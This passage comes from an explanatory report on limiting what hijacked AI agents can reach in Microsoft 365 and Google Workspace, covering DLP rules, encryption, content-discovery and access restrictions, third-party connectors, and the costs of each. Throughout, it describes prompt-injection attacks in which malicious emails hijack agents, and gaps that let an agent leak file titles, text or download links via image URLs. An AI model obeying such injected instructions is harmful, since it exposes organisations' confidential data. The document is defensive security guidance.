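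Until 2026 the rule protected only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Microsoft used each file's web address to look up its label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) describes how Word, Excel and PowerPoint now pass the label on directly, so the rule also works for files on a laptop or in another company's cloud storage. Microsoft scheduled the change to start in mid-April (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). The change closes a gap for people who use Copilot inside Office apps, but it matters less for Cowork, which can't reach files on an employee's device.

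A DLP rule may not prevent the theft that PromptArmor demonstrated. The rule stops Copilot from processing a file's content, but Copilot can still cite the file. Cowork could also leak a file's download link without reading the file, and Microsoft's instructions don't cover these links. An organisation that relies on DLP for its most sensitive files should therefore also encrypt them or block downloads.

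Microsoft is also developing a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing emails from outside the organisation. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes a preview, with general release planned for February 2027. Organisations have to turn the rule on. It could prevent attacks such as EchoLeak, which began with an external email, but Copilot would also no longer summarise a supplier's message. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could still send instructions by internal email.

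### The setting that blocks content analysis

Microsoft introduced the BlockContentAnalysisServices setting in mid-2024. It prevents Office apps from sending a labelled file's text to Microsoft's online services for analysis, so Copilot can't work with the file in those apps. The setting doesn't appear in Purview's ordinary screens. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* gives an example of the PowerShell command an administrator has to use:

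`Set-Label -Identity 'Market Sensitive' -Settings @{BlockContentAnalysisServices ="true"}`

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend the setting from some to all of the services that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported in October that the wider block was in effect in supported versions of the apps and applied automatically to existing labels. A company that set this up two years ago may therefore find that more features have stopped working, including some of the checks that warn employees before they break a DLP rule.

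The setting is less useful against an agent that works outside the Office apps. Bertram quotes Microsoft's statement that the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. In Redmond's test, Copilot Chat found the labelled documents but couldn't summarise them, which suggests more protection than Microsoft describes. But the test dates from around late 2024, and an organisation shouldn't rely on protection that Microsoft doesn't promise.

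### Which of these work for Cowork?

Microsoft documents Cowork separately from the rest of Copilot because it works for longer and across several apps. Microsoft's June 2026 page on Cowork and Purview says that users must have both the VIEW and EXTRACT rights before AI apps can return encrypted data. Microsoft's application card for Cowork says the agent can't read encrypted files at all. If the card is right, encryption protects more files than the June page suggests, but a security team should plan for the weaker protection described on that page.

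The June page has no section on DLP, and the rules don't seem to have covered Cowork when it went on general release that month. On 8 September Microsoft (2026) listed an extension of DLP to Cowork as in development, with a preview planned for September and general release for October. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reported on 9 November that the rules now stop Cowork from processing labelled files and emails. Existing Copilot policies apply to Cowork automatically. If an organisation adopted Cowork in June, its DLP rules may have protected its files from Copilot Chat but not from Cowork over the summer.

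| Mechanism | A file an agent may still read | Does it apply to Cowork? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with VIEW but not EXTRACT | A file the agent's own user encrypted | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Encryption with user-defined permissions | A file the user has open or names in a prompt | Not addressed on Microsoft's Cowork page |
| DLP rule for chosen labels | A file the user uploads | Yes, according to Hoitingh |
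| BlockContentAnalysisServices | Possibly any labelled file, if the agent works outside the Office apps | Not addressed on Microsoft's Cowork page |

For most companies, a DLP rule for the top one or two labels is a sensible start because it has little effect on employees' work outside Copilot. Encryption is worth adding for files if a stolen copy could be used to do serious harm.

### What titles and calendars still give away

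None of the four mechanisms hides a file's title, which can reveal a secret by itself. Microsoft indexes titles and other metadata, such as author and date, so that people can find protected documents. A title is also short enough to leak in an image address, as SearchLeak showed.

Similarly, a label on a meeting invitation protects the description but not the date, time or recipients. An attacker who sees that a finance director has three meetings in a week with an insolvency lawyer might guess that the company is in financial trouble without reading the agenda.

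A label on a site or team doesn't apply to the files, pages or messages inside it. If an administrator labels the reorganisation site "Highly Confidential" and creates a DLP rule for that label, Copilot can still process every unlabelled document there. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. If a planner pastes a paragraph from the redundancy plan into a chat, the agent can read that paragraph even if a label stops it from reading the plan.

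Microsoft advises people to leave revealing words out of the titles of sensitive files. That is easy for new files, but a company won't rename thousands of old ones. Restricted Content Discovery can hide all of a site's files and their titles from Copilot's searches, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Labelling the files that nobody labelled

A DLP rule based on labels can't protect a file that has no label. Most organisations have years of such files, and employees won't label them by hand. Purview can apply labels automatically by scanning files for sensitive information, such as card or passport numbers, or for patterns that the organisation defines.

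According to Hoitingh, Microsoft is raising the limit to 500,000 files per day for each tenant. At that rate, Purview could in theory label every file in Priya's company in a day. A tenant with 20 million files would need 40 days. An administrator can first run a simulation, which shows what a policy would label without changing anything.

An administrator can also give every file in a library the same default label. Files already in the library used to stay unlabelled until somebody edited them. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, describes a new policy that labels these older files too, but each tenant can have only one such policy, covering at most 10 sites.

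Microsoft doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for automatic labelling. Missing sensitive files and labelling harmless ones by mistake both matter, because sensitive files are usually a small minority. Suppose 10,000 of the 500,000 files in Priya's company are sensitive, and a policy correctly labels 90 per cent of them but also labels 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Sensitive files | Harmless files |
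|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Not labelled | 1,000 | 480,200 |

Even at these seemingly low, invented error rates, more than half of the labelled files would be harmless, and a DLP rule would needlessly stop Copilot from reading them. A hijacked agent could still read 1,000 sensitive files. Many of them would probably lack an obvious pattern, since a redundancy plan, for example, may contain no card or passport numbers.

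A company can measure its own error rates by checking a random sample of the files that a simulation selects and another of those it leaves out. The second sample has to be large. If none of 300 unselected files is sensitive, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, but 1 per cent of the 481,200 unlabelled files in this example is still about 4,800 files. The company should also repeat the check after Microsoft updates its detectors. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warns that planned improvements will change which files existing policies match.

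Microsoft plans to add a DLP rule that would keep Cowork from using unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (3 December 2026). The article gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both preview and general release. Hoitingh describes a similar announcement at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, along with scanning of uploaded files. The new rule should reduce the damage from missing labels, but it will still depend on Purview recognising that a file is sensitive. Until it arrives, access clean-up and site restrictions are the main ways to keep unlabelled files from Cowork.

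### Labels on files the agent creates

As with download blocking, a hijacked agent might copy sensitive text into a new file and leak a link to that file. If the new file had no label, the copied text would lose the original label's protection.

To prevent this, Microsoft makes new files inherit labels from their sources. If Cowork uses a "Confidential" document and a "Highly Confidential" one to write a report, the report gets the "Highly Confidential" label and any encryption that comes with it. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as supporting this.

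In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026), a consultant, describes testing label inheritance in Copilot with invented papers about a company takeover called Project Atlas. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation about the papers into a Word report. The report was labelled Highly Confidential, although he never chose a label. He checked the label in Word because Copilot's statement that it had kept the classification was only generated text. He tested one file and doesn't report trying to make Copilot drop the label.

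Inheritance protects a stolen file only if the inherited label encrypts it. Microsoft's example label, "Confidential\Anyone (unrestricted)", adds a footer but no encryption, so a thief with a link to the document could read all of it. Inheritance also gives no protection if the source had no label, or if the agent puts the text in an image URL instead of a document.

Microsoft says Copilot won't add the text if it can't apply the inherited label, for example because the destination file is read-only. But users can normally replace an inherited label, or remove it if the organisation doesn't require one. Microsoft doesn't explain whether a hijacked Cowork could do this on the user's behalf. Requiring labels, and a reason for lowering them, would at least make such a change easier to notice.

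### When DLP failed in February 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarised emails labelled confidential despite DLP rules that should have prevented it. John reports that the cause was a code error affecting emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders seem to have been unaffected, according to Redmond's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*.

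Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and *The Register* covered Microsoft's acknowledgement 28 days later, on 18 February. The fault must have existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem, but it is unclear when the fix reached every customer. Redmond thinks Microsoft was slow to acknowledge the fault but then fixed it promptly. He also tested a DLP rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the email but did not disclose its content, so the rule worked as intended.

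During the fault, Copilot summarised messages only for the people who had sent or drafted them, so the direct harm was probably small. The fault would have mattered much more if an attacker had hijacked Copilot during those weeks, because a senior manager's Sent Items folder can contain years of confidential decisions.

A second control helps only if it works in the situation where the first one fails. Encryption that withheld the EXTRACT right would not have protected emails that users had encrypted themselves, because they would have kept every right to them. Restricted Access Control doesn't cover mailboxes, and removing employees' access to their own sent mail would make their jobs harder. The most useful second control here would have been to stop the agent from sending the text out.

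Customers could have found the fault in Microsoft's code earlier by testing, although they could not have fixed it. An administrator can put labelled messages in the Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts of a test account, and labelled documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, each containing a different invented fact. Asking Copilot Chat and Cowork for each fact once a month would show whether the rule still works in every location. A company that tested only the Inbox in January would have missed the fault.

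## Do the restrictions hold for agents from other companies and in Google Workspace?

Employees can also work on Microsoft 365 files with ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini Enterprise, which reach the files through connectors. If Priya connects one of these products, a malicious email could hijack that agent instead of Cowork.

Whether the company's restrictions still help depends mainly on who enforces them. Microsoft checks Priya's permissions before it releases a file, so that check applies to every agent. A rule that takes effect only inside Copilot doesn't restrict other agents.

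### Live connectors and copied files

A live connector, which Microsoft calls federated, requests content when Priya asks a question. Microsoft checks her rights each time, so if she lost access to a site this morning, her agent can't open it this afternoon. A synced connector copies files into the AI company's storage beforehand and searches the copies. This can improve search results, but the AI company must then keep its own record of who may see each file, and that record can be out of date.

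Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's systems, offers both kinds for SharePoint. Google's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* explains that one sync records which groups may see a document and another, the identity sync, records who belongs to each group. Suppose one of the 12 planners moves to sales and an administrator removes her from the planning group. The change reaches the copied data only at the next identity sync, which the company can schedule at intervals from 30 minutes to seven days. With the weekly schedule, somebody who hijacked her agent could read the reorganisation site's 5,000 files for up to a week after she lost access to the originals.

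Updating the files more often doesn't solve this. By default, Gemini Enterprise collects new and changed files every three hours, but these updates leave out group changes and deletions, so a file deleted from SharePoint stays in the copy until the next full sync. Google also offers real-time updates for SharePoint, but these leave out identity data too, according to its *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store*.

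Copying also requires much broader permissions than live search. Google's *Microsoft SharePoint configuration* lets administrators choose full control of all sites or only selected ones, both as application permissions. In Priya's tenant, full control of all sites would cover all 500,000 files. The block download policy probably wouldn't stop the copying, because Microsoft exempts apps that run under their own identity. Google's live search uses delegated permissions, so it reaches only what the signed-in user can open.

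OpenAI has stopped copying files this way. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* report that in August 2026 it shut down the syncs employees had set up themselves, and in October it retired the administrator-managed ones. The administrator-managed sync for Teams had requested permission to read all chats and channel messages in the tenant, according to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT now reads SharePoint and Teams live. Claude's connector also reads data live, and Anthropic says it doesn't cache file content.

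Even with a live connector, Anthropic keeps whatever the connector retrieves as part of any stored chat. If the planner asked Claude about the redundancy plan in March, the retrieved text could still be in her chat history after she moves to sales.

### Microsoft's comparison of four assistants

In results dated 18 May 2026, Microsoft compared Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. It asked each product to summarise the same linked SharePoint file and varied the file's protection. ChatGPT used GPT 5.5 Thinking and Claude used Opus 4.7, while Copilot and Gemini selected their models automatically.

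| Protection on the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no permission | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Label, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Encrypting label, user has access | Read it | Didn't decrypt it | Didn't decrypt it | Didn't decrypt it |
| Encrypting label, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Didn't decrypt it | Didn't decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
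| Encrypting label without EXTRACT, file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
| RCD, file recently used | Found it | Found it, after several prompts | Found it | Found it |
| RCD, file not recently used | Didn't find it | Didn't find it | Didn't find it | Didn't find it |
| RAC, user outside the permitted groups | No access | No access | No access | Gave a summary based on search metadata |

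Ordinary permissions held in every case, and encryption held in most. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can't open encrypted files because it can't prove that it is acting for someone with the right to open them. An encrypting label therefore blocks the connector even if Priya has full rights to the file. This is good for security, but it also prevents her from using ChatGPT on the file for legitimate reasons.

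The DLP rule didn't stop any of the three outside products, because it only blocks Copilot from using the text. A company that allows those products should also encrypt its most sensitive files or exclude them in each product's own settings.

Withholding EXTRACT also failed, though Microsoft tested it with add-ins, which run inside Excel, rather than with connectors. Excel has to decrypt a workbook to show it to Priya, and the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins could then summarise it even though she had no right to copy from it. Microsoft tested only Excel, but OpenAI has since released a Word add-in, which became available by default to ChatGPT Enterprise customers in October. Microsoft 365 administrators still have to allow the add-in, so they can withhold it from people who handle files with this restriction.

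Claude's summary of the file under Restricted Access Control came from search metadata. Microsoft announced in July that search would also apply this restriction, which should have closed the gap because Claude's connector depends on SharePoint search.

The "content preview" is harder to explain. Claude hadn't decrypted the encrypted file in the test without a DLP rule, and a rule aimed at Copilot shouldn't make a file easier for Claude to open. Perhaps the two files differed in some other way, or Claude's results varied between attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so each result may come from a single attempt.

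Restricted Content Discovery (RCD) may not stop an agent that already has a file's address. In the tests, none of the products found the file that the user hadn't recently used, even though the prompt included a link. But RCD doesn't change permissions, and OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* now advises people to paste a direct link when ChatGPT can't read a file it has found. RCD isn't among the restrictions that OpenAI lists as still applying to such a request.

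An independent test supports the narrower claim that RCD hides files from an outside agent's search. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) describes asking Claude to find information about the website's own book. Claude returned files from other sites but none from the site that held the book's chapters, where RCD was on.

Microsoft was testing its competitors' products, and it makes similar claims in marketing that compares Copilot with Gemini. It tested those products against a rule designed for Copilot and did not say whether it had turned on any equivalent settings in them. The broad pattern is still credible because it matches how the controls work, but the individual results are weaker evidence, especially as the products have changed since May.

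### Restrictions in the other companies' products

OpenAI offers a substitute for the missing DLP rule. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can exclude SharePoint files with particular sensitivity labels from ChatGPT and allow or block whole sites. They can also exclude labelled Outlook messages, but they must add every sublabel separately, and the setting doesn't check labels on attached files. A company that excludes only "Highly Confidential" emails may therefore still expose a "Highly Confidential" file to ChatGPT if it is attached to an unlabelled email.

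Other companies have added similar filters. Donthini (2026) announced in *Rovo Enhances SharePoint & OneDrive Connector with Sensitivity Label Blocking* that administrators could keep labelled files out of Rovo, the AI assistant from the software company Atlassian. Gemini Enterprise's live connector lets administrators include or exclude particular SharePoint sites and folders.

Anthropic's security guide for the Claude connector doesn't describe any way to filter by site or label. It says that delegated permissions "inherently respect" Microsoft 365's DLP policies, which conflicts with Microsoft's result. Both could be true if Anthropic means DLP rules that change who may open a file, since those rules would limit Claude as well as the user. But customers shouldn't assume that a rule written for Copilot also covers Claude.

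Neither ChatGPT's live search nor Claude's connector supports Sites.Selected, the Microsoft permission that limits an app to named sites. Both need Sites.Read.All instead. If Priya's company allows ChatGPT to use only five sites, OpenAI's filter enforces that limit, but Microsoft would still release files to ChatGPT from any site she can open. A fault in the filter could therefore expose all 40,000 of her files.

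An employee might also avoid the company's filters by connecting a work account to a personal ChatGPT or Claude account. OpenAI can block new connections like these, but the customer has to ask OpenAI's support team, and existing connections keep working. Anthropic offers a similar setting.

Microsoft's Conditional Access rules also work differently when Anthropic's servers make the requests. A rule that permits access only from the office network blocks Claude for everyone, because the requests come from Anthropic's network. Exempting Anthropic's addresses restores access but removes the location check. A rule that requires a company-managed device still works, but it checks the device Priya used when she connected Claude, not the one she is using now.

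The Claude connector can also do more damage than it could in April, when it could only read. If an organisation turns on the newer tools, Claude can send email, post in Teams, and create, move or delete files. It can't attach files to emails, but a hijacked agent could still put stolen text in the message. Claude normally asks for approval before sending, but a user can choose a mode in which it may send without asking.

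For organisations that used the connector before these tools existed, some of the tools are blocked by default. On or after 9 December 2026, Anthropic will change most of those blocks to "Needs approval" unless an administrator has already chosen a setting. An administrator who wants to keep Claude from sending email should explicitly block the sending tools before that date.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

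Google Workspace is Google's office suite, which includes Gmail, Drive, Docs and Sheets. Gemini works inside all of them and, like Copilot, has the same access as its user. Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data* describes one useful exception. If a director gives her assistant access to her inbox, the assistant's Gemini can't read it. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, by contrast, can search shared mailboxes that the user has permission to open.

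The most useful Google control disables downloading, printing and copying of a Drive file. Gemini can't access a file for a user under this restriction, according to Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files*. Google is much clearer about this than Microsoft is about its block download policy, since sources disagree about whether Copilot can still read files under that policy.

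A file's owner can set this limit for viewers and commenters. Administrators can set it with a data protection rule, Google's form of DLP, and can extend it to editors and owners. Google (2025) announced that extension in July 2025. The rules are available only in certain editions of Workspace, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus.

The choice between the two versions affects which documents a hijacked agent can read. Suppose three of the 12 planners can edit the redundancy plan and the other nine can only view it. If the limit covers only viewers and commenters, the three editors' agents can presumably still read the plan. If it covers everybody, none of the 12 agents should be able to. In that case, the editors can keep working on the plan, including copying and pasting within it, but they can't download or print it. However, Google warns that people can still print a file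 in Preview mode.

Companies can combine this limit with Drive labels, which classify files much as sensitivity labels do. A data protection rule can disable downloading, printing and copying for every file with a label such as "Confidential". This blocks Gemini from those files, as Microsoft's DLP rule does with Copilot, but it also restricts the people who use them. Google's instructions for the rule don't describe an option that restricts only Gemini.

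Trust rules work earlier, by controlling which people and groups may share Drive files with each other. An administrator could use them to keep the planners from sharing files with the sales department, which would also leave fewer files for a hijacked agent to find.

An administrator can also stop Gemini from using some or all Workspace data. Turning off Gemini's features in one program is not enough. Google warns that users can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they own, even if an administrator has turned off the features in Drive and Docs. Instructions injected through an email might also be able to make Gemini in Gmail read the spreadsheet.

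Google administrators can limit which outside apps may connect to Workspace and what data those apps may request. But ChatGPT's own filters are less precise for Google Drive than for SharePoint. Administrators can allow or block whole shared drives, and can separately block employees' own files, but they can't exclude particular folders or files, or files with a particular Drive label. A company that wants to keep its most sensitive Drive files from ChatGPT could put them on a separate shared drive and block that drive. Google's instructions for disabling downloads mention Gemini but not outside agents, so a company would need to test whether the limit also stops ChatGPT.

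| Microsoft 365 control | Closest Google Workspace control | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| App consent | Limits on outside apps | Both control which apps may connect and what they may request |
| Restricted Access Control | Trust rules, in part | Trust rules control sharing between people and groups, not entry to one site |
| Restricted Content Discovery | No clear counterpart | Disabling downloads keeps Gemini out, but also restricts people |
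| Block download policy | Disabling download, print and copy | Google says its version also stops Gemini from reading the file |
| Encryption with VIEW but not EXTRACT | Disabling download, print and copy | Google's limit doesn't encrypt the file, so a stolen copy remains readable |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Data protection rule based on a Drive label | Google's rule restricts people as well as Gemini |

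Microsoft's comparison covered only SharePoint files, so it doesn't show whether Google's controls work as Google describes. An administrator can check by repeating the earlier test with an invented figure in a Drive document that nobody is allowed to download. The test should include Gemini in both Gmail and Docs, and use both an editor's account and a viewer's.

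## What do the restrictions cost in everyday work?

Google's download limit keeps Gemini out of a file by restricting the file's human users as well, and several of Microsoft's controls work the same way. Employees can therefore lose features they rely on. Administrators have to license, set up and maintain each restriction, and handle support requests when something stops working.

### What employees lose

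Of these restrictions, download blocking removes the most features. People on a protected site can't print, sync or move files, or open them in the desktop versions of Word and Excel. A Power Automate flow that moves approved invoices to an archive site, for example, will stop working. Microsoft warns that the policy may affect other apps and that images may not display properly on sites built from its older templates, so it recommends testing the policy on some users first. A company worried only about meeting recordings can block only those downloads.

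The drawbacks of Restricted Content Discovery (RCD) are harder to notice. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites can make Copilot's answers inaccurate as well as incomplete. Suppose the personnel department hides the site that holds the current travel policy, but an old draft remains on a project site. An employee who asks Copilot about hotel limits may get last year's figure and have no reason to doubt it. In tenants where Microsoft has removed the exception for recently used files, Copilot also can't find a document the employee edited yesterday if it is on a hidden site.

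The label setting that blocks content analysis disables several small conveniences. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, employees lose automatic document summaries, suggested replies in Outlook, and text prediction in Outlook and Word. In classic Outlook they also lose policy tips, which warn them when a message seems to break a data loss prevention (DLP) rule.

Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* (2024) compares two emails containing credit card details. Outlook displayed a tip for the email labelled Public, but not for the one whose label blocked content analysis. Redmond, who wrote the article, considers this a small inconvenience because Microsoft's servers can still stop the message, although the employee doesn't get a chance to correct the mistake before sending the email.

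The DLP rule that keeps external emails from Copilot could cause more disruption. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) notes that the rule covers old messages as well as new ones, so the same prompt can suddenly produce a different answer. The rule also treats email from a sister company as external if the company has its own tenant, even when the tenants are formally linked. The article suggests applying the rule only to accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as executives'.

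### Working on encrypted files

Encryption can interfere with search and with several people editing a file at once, but two tenant settings prevent most of this. One allows SharePoint and OneDrive to process encrypted files. Microsoft says that without it, employees can't search the text of these files and DLP rules can't check it. Files already encrypted when the administrator turns the setting on don't benefit until someone edits them or uploads them again.

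With this setting on, SharePoint can also inspect new and edited files whose permissions a user chose, according to Microsoft's current instructions. Redmond had earlier found that SharePoint didn't index the text of such files. The change helps employees find their documents but may also help a hijacked agent do so, so an organisation that relied on the old behaviour should retest.

The other setting lets several people edit an encrypted file at once in the desktop apps, with AutoSave working. Without it, Microsoft says, people have to take turns or use the browser versions. Even with it, one person with an outdated version of Office, possibly a guest from another company, can stop co-authoring and AutoSave for everybody in the file. Search and co-authoring remain unavailable for files with Double Key Encryption or with access that expires on a set date.

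In April 2026 an administrator posting as Tiffanyb asked on Microsoft's forum why AutoSave was off for files labelled "Highly Confidential". Co-authoring was turned on, but Office was prompting staff to save a copy of each file and upload it to SharePoint again. A Microsoft employee replied that the label's encryption might be the cause. One forum post doesn't show how common the problem is, but the workaround leaves staff with two copies of a confidential file, and they have to keep track of which is current.

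Whatever the settings, nobody can print, download or export an encrypted document from the browser versions of Office. If the label also withholds the EXTRACT right, people can't copy text, take screenshots in the desktop apps or filter data in Excel, according to Microsoft. When they present the file in a Teams meeting, other participants see a black area instead of the document.

### What administrators take on

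The restrictions a company can use depend on its licences. With Microsoft's E3 licence and one Copilot user, it can block downloads, which burdens employees heavily. But it cannot use the DLP rule for labelled files, which would hardly affect their work outside Copilot.

Administrators can set up the block download policy and the label setting for content analysis only in PowerShell. A new administrator who doesn't know this could spend a long time working out why Copilot is greyed out in Word. When Microsoft extended the content-analysis setting to more features, its *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) advised companies to warn their helpdesks.

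Many changes also take effect only after a delay, which makes faults hard to diagnose. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes long waits during tests of new DLP features, including the block on external email. The other waiting times below come from Microsoft.

| Change | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Allowing Restricted Access Control in the tenant | Up to an hour |
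| Publishing a new encrypting label | At least an hour with a few test users, then at least a day before wider release |
| Turning on co-authoring for encrypted files | 24 hours |
| Applying RCD to a site with more than 500,000 items | Possibly over a week |
| Applying some new DLP policies | Days |

An administrator who tests a rule too early may conclude that it is faulty and change a correct configuration.

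Restricted Access Control (RAC) needs regular upkeep. A new team member must be in the permitted group and also have permission to use the site, so an administrator who updates only one of these leaves them locked out. Microsoft provides a report of recent refusals, which can reveal such mistakes. If one accountant was refused 30 times in a week, for example, somebody probably forgot to add her to the group.

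Mistakes with labels can be worse. If an administrator deletes a label that is still in use instead of withdrawing it from employees' menus, files with that label lose their encryption when people download them from SharePoint. If an administrator adds encryption to an existing label, people who sync files to their laptops may be unable to save their changes. The co-authoring setting is also hard to reverse because turning it off can erase the labels of unencrypted files, and DLP rules that rely on those labels would then miss the files.

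Access reviews also take up site owners' time. An administrator can request reviews for up to 100 sites at once, according to PromptArmor, so a company with 2,000 sites would need 20 batches. If each review took half an hour, the owners would spend 1,000 hours on them. That is a strong reason to review the sites with the most sensitive files first and to archive unused ones without a full review.

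### Messages that explain a block

Employees who don't know that a restriction is deliberate are likely to report it as a fault. Until July 2026, Copilot's explanation varied with the rule that blocked the content. Microsoft (2026) then introduced a standard message saying that an organisational policy restricted access to some content. The message appears when a policy blocks labelled files, external emails, prompts containing sensitive information or web searches. Microsoft advises companies to update their helpdesk instructions so that staff recognise it.

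The message ends with a link to more information. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that companies can now choose where it leads. A useful page would list the labels that block Copilot and name somebody who can correct a wrong label. Microsoft's *Configure organization policy link for blocked Copilot Chat users* (2026) describes a similar link for people who aren't allowed to use Copilot Chat at all.

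SharePoint sites with download blocking display a banner that explains the restriction and refers people to the IT department. People whom RAC blocks from a site can follow a link to the company's guidance, but all restricted sites in the tenant must use the same link.

Copilot's standard message covers DLP rules but not RCD, so an employee may get no explanation when RCD makes an answer incomplete. The hidden site has a "Restricted" tag on its home page, but someone who relies on Copilot to find things may never go there.

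### How many companies have held Copilot back?

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported on 21 July that 66 per cent of organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 people who make IT, security or infrastructure decisions at organisations using Microsoft 365, 93 per cent of them in the United States or Canada.

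The 66 per cent figure is weak evidence about companies in general. CoreView's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question or how the respondents were found. The figure combines delays with cancellations, so a company that waited a month counts the same as one that gave up. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. CoreView also sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions, which its chief executive promotes in the announcement.

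According to CoreView, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI was already revealing sensitive information inside their organisations. Palmer (2026), in the press report *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead writes that 73 per cent of the organisations that had delayed or cancelled deployment did so because of this worry.

Other sources describe caution, though they don't confirm CoreView's number. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* found a cautious approach in conversations with dozens of technology executives. A Microsoft partner quoted in techpartner.news' *Partners say paid Copilot take-up remains selective as customers weigh AI options* names disorganised SharePoint files and the work of setting up Purview among the main obstacles to wider use.

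Even so, Copilot adoption is accelerating, according to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026), which cites Microsoft's figure of more than 30 million paid Copilot licences, about 6.75 per cent of Microsoft 365's installed base. This is compatible with CoreView's result, because a company can delay Copilot and buy it later, or buy it for only a few employees.

CoreView's survey shows more about the harm from neglected permissions than about the burden of restrictions. A company that postpones Copilot because its files are overshared loses whatever help the assistant would have given, and it still has to clean up the permissions. In the survey, 63 per cent said they put off or limited access reviews because the reviews take too long, and 46 per cent struggled to get employees to complete them.

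None of these figures measures how much working time employees lose to restrictions or how often they get round them. A company can find out by applying a restriction to one department for a month, counting the helpdesk calls and refused requests, and asking staff which tasks now take longer and what they do instead. If people have started emailing each other copies of files, the restriction may have increased the number of places where a hijacked agent can find those files.

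### One finance site under four controls

Suppose the finance department in Priya's company has 40 members and keeps 5,000 files on one SharePoint site. Somebody has shared the site with the whole company, so the other 960 employees can read the files too. The table shows what changes if an administrator applies each control alone. The encryption in the last row lets members edit and save files but withholds the EXTRACT right.

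| Control | What a hijacked agent can still do | What the 40 members lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read the files and leak text or download links, whichever employee it works for | Nothing |
| RAC, limited to the 40 members | All of this, but only if it works for a member | Easy sharing with colleagues outside the department |
| RCD | Open a file if it has the address, whichever employee it works for | Copilot's and organisation-wide search's help in finding the files |
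| Download blocking | Possibly read files and leak their text, but not obtain download links | Desktop Excel and Word, printing, syncing, moving files to other sites, and possibly Copilot's summaries |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | See titles, and read files that its own user encrypted | Copying, filtering in Excel, presenting in Teams, and Copilot's summaries |

RAC is the best place to start because it mostly affects people who don't need the files. If an attacker hijacks four random employees' agents, as in the earlier example, RAC lowers the chance that at least one of them can read the site to about 15 per cent. It mainly inconveniences people the administrator overlooked, such as a project manager outside finance who checks a budget there every month.

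Download blocking and encryption also limit what a member's hijacked agent can do, but they interfere with the members' main work. An accountant who can't filter a spreadsheet of 20,000 payments may be unable to do the job. Someone who only checks a few figures in the browser has less need for desktop Excel.

The department can avoid much of this by separating its files. If 200 of the 5,000 contain payroll and bank details, an administrator could move those to a separate site and block downloads only there. Members would work normally on the other 4,800. A DLP rule for the most sensitive label could keep Copilot and Cowork out of the 200 files without disabling Excel's filters.

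Small inconveniences add up across a company. If each of the department's 40 members lost five minutes a day to blocked downloads, the department would lose 3 hours and 20 minutes of work daily. If the company blocked downloads everywhere and all 1,000 employees lost the same five minutes, it would lose about 83 hours a day, or more than ten people's working days. The five minutes is an invented figure, but a trial in one department would measure the actual loss.

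Download blocking is especially risky to combine with encryption because it forces people to use the browser, where files with Double Key Encryption don't open. The browser versions may also fail to open encrypted workbooks that contain data from Power Query, Excel's tool for importing data from other sources. Microsoft advises using desktop Excel for those workbooks, but download blocking prevents this. Finance staff could therefore lose access to their own workbooks even when both restrictions work as intended.

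### Matching restrictions to groups of staff

A company can limit how much the restrictions disrupt everyday work by giving different staff different settings. PromptArmor's May 2026 guide to Cowork describes three postures, or levels of caution.

| Setting | High utility | Balanced | Security-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can install Cowork | Everybody | Chosen people or groups | Nobody |
| Who can use Anthropic's models | Everybody | Chosen people or groups | Nobody |
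| Plugins | All available | Block those that change data in outside services | Block all |

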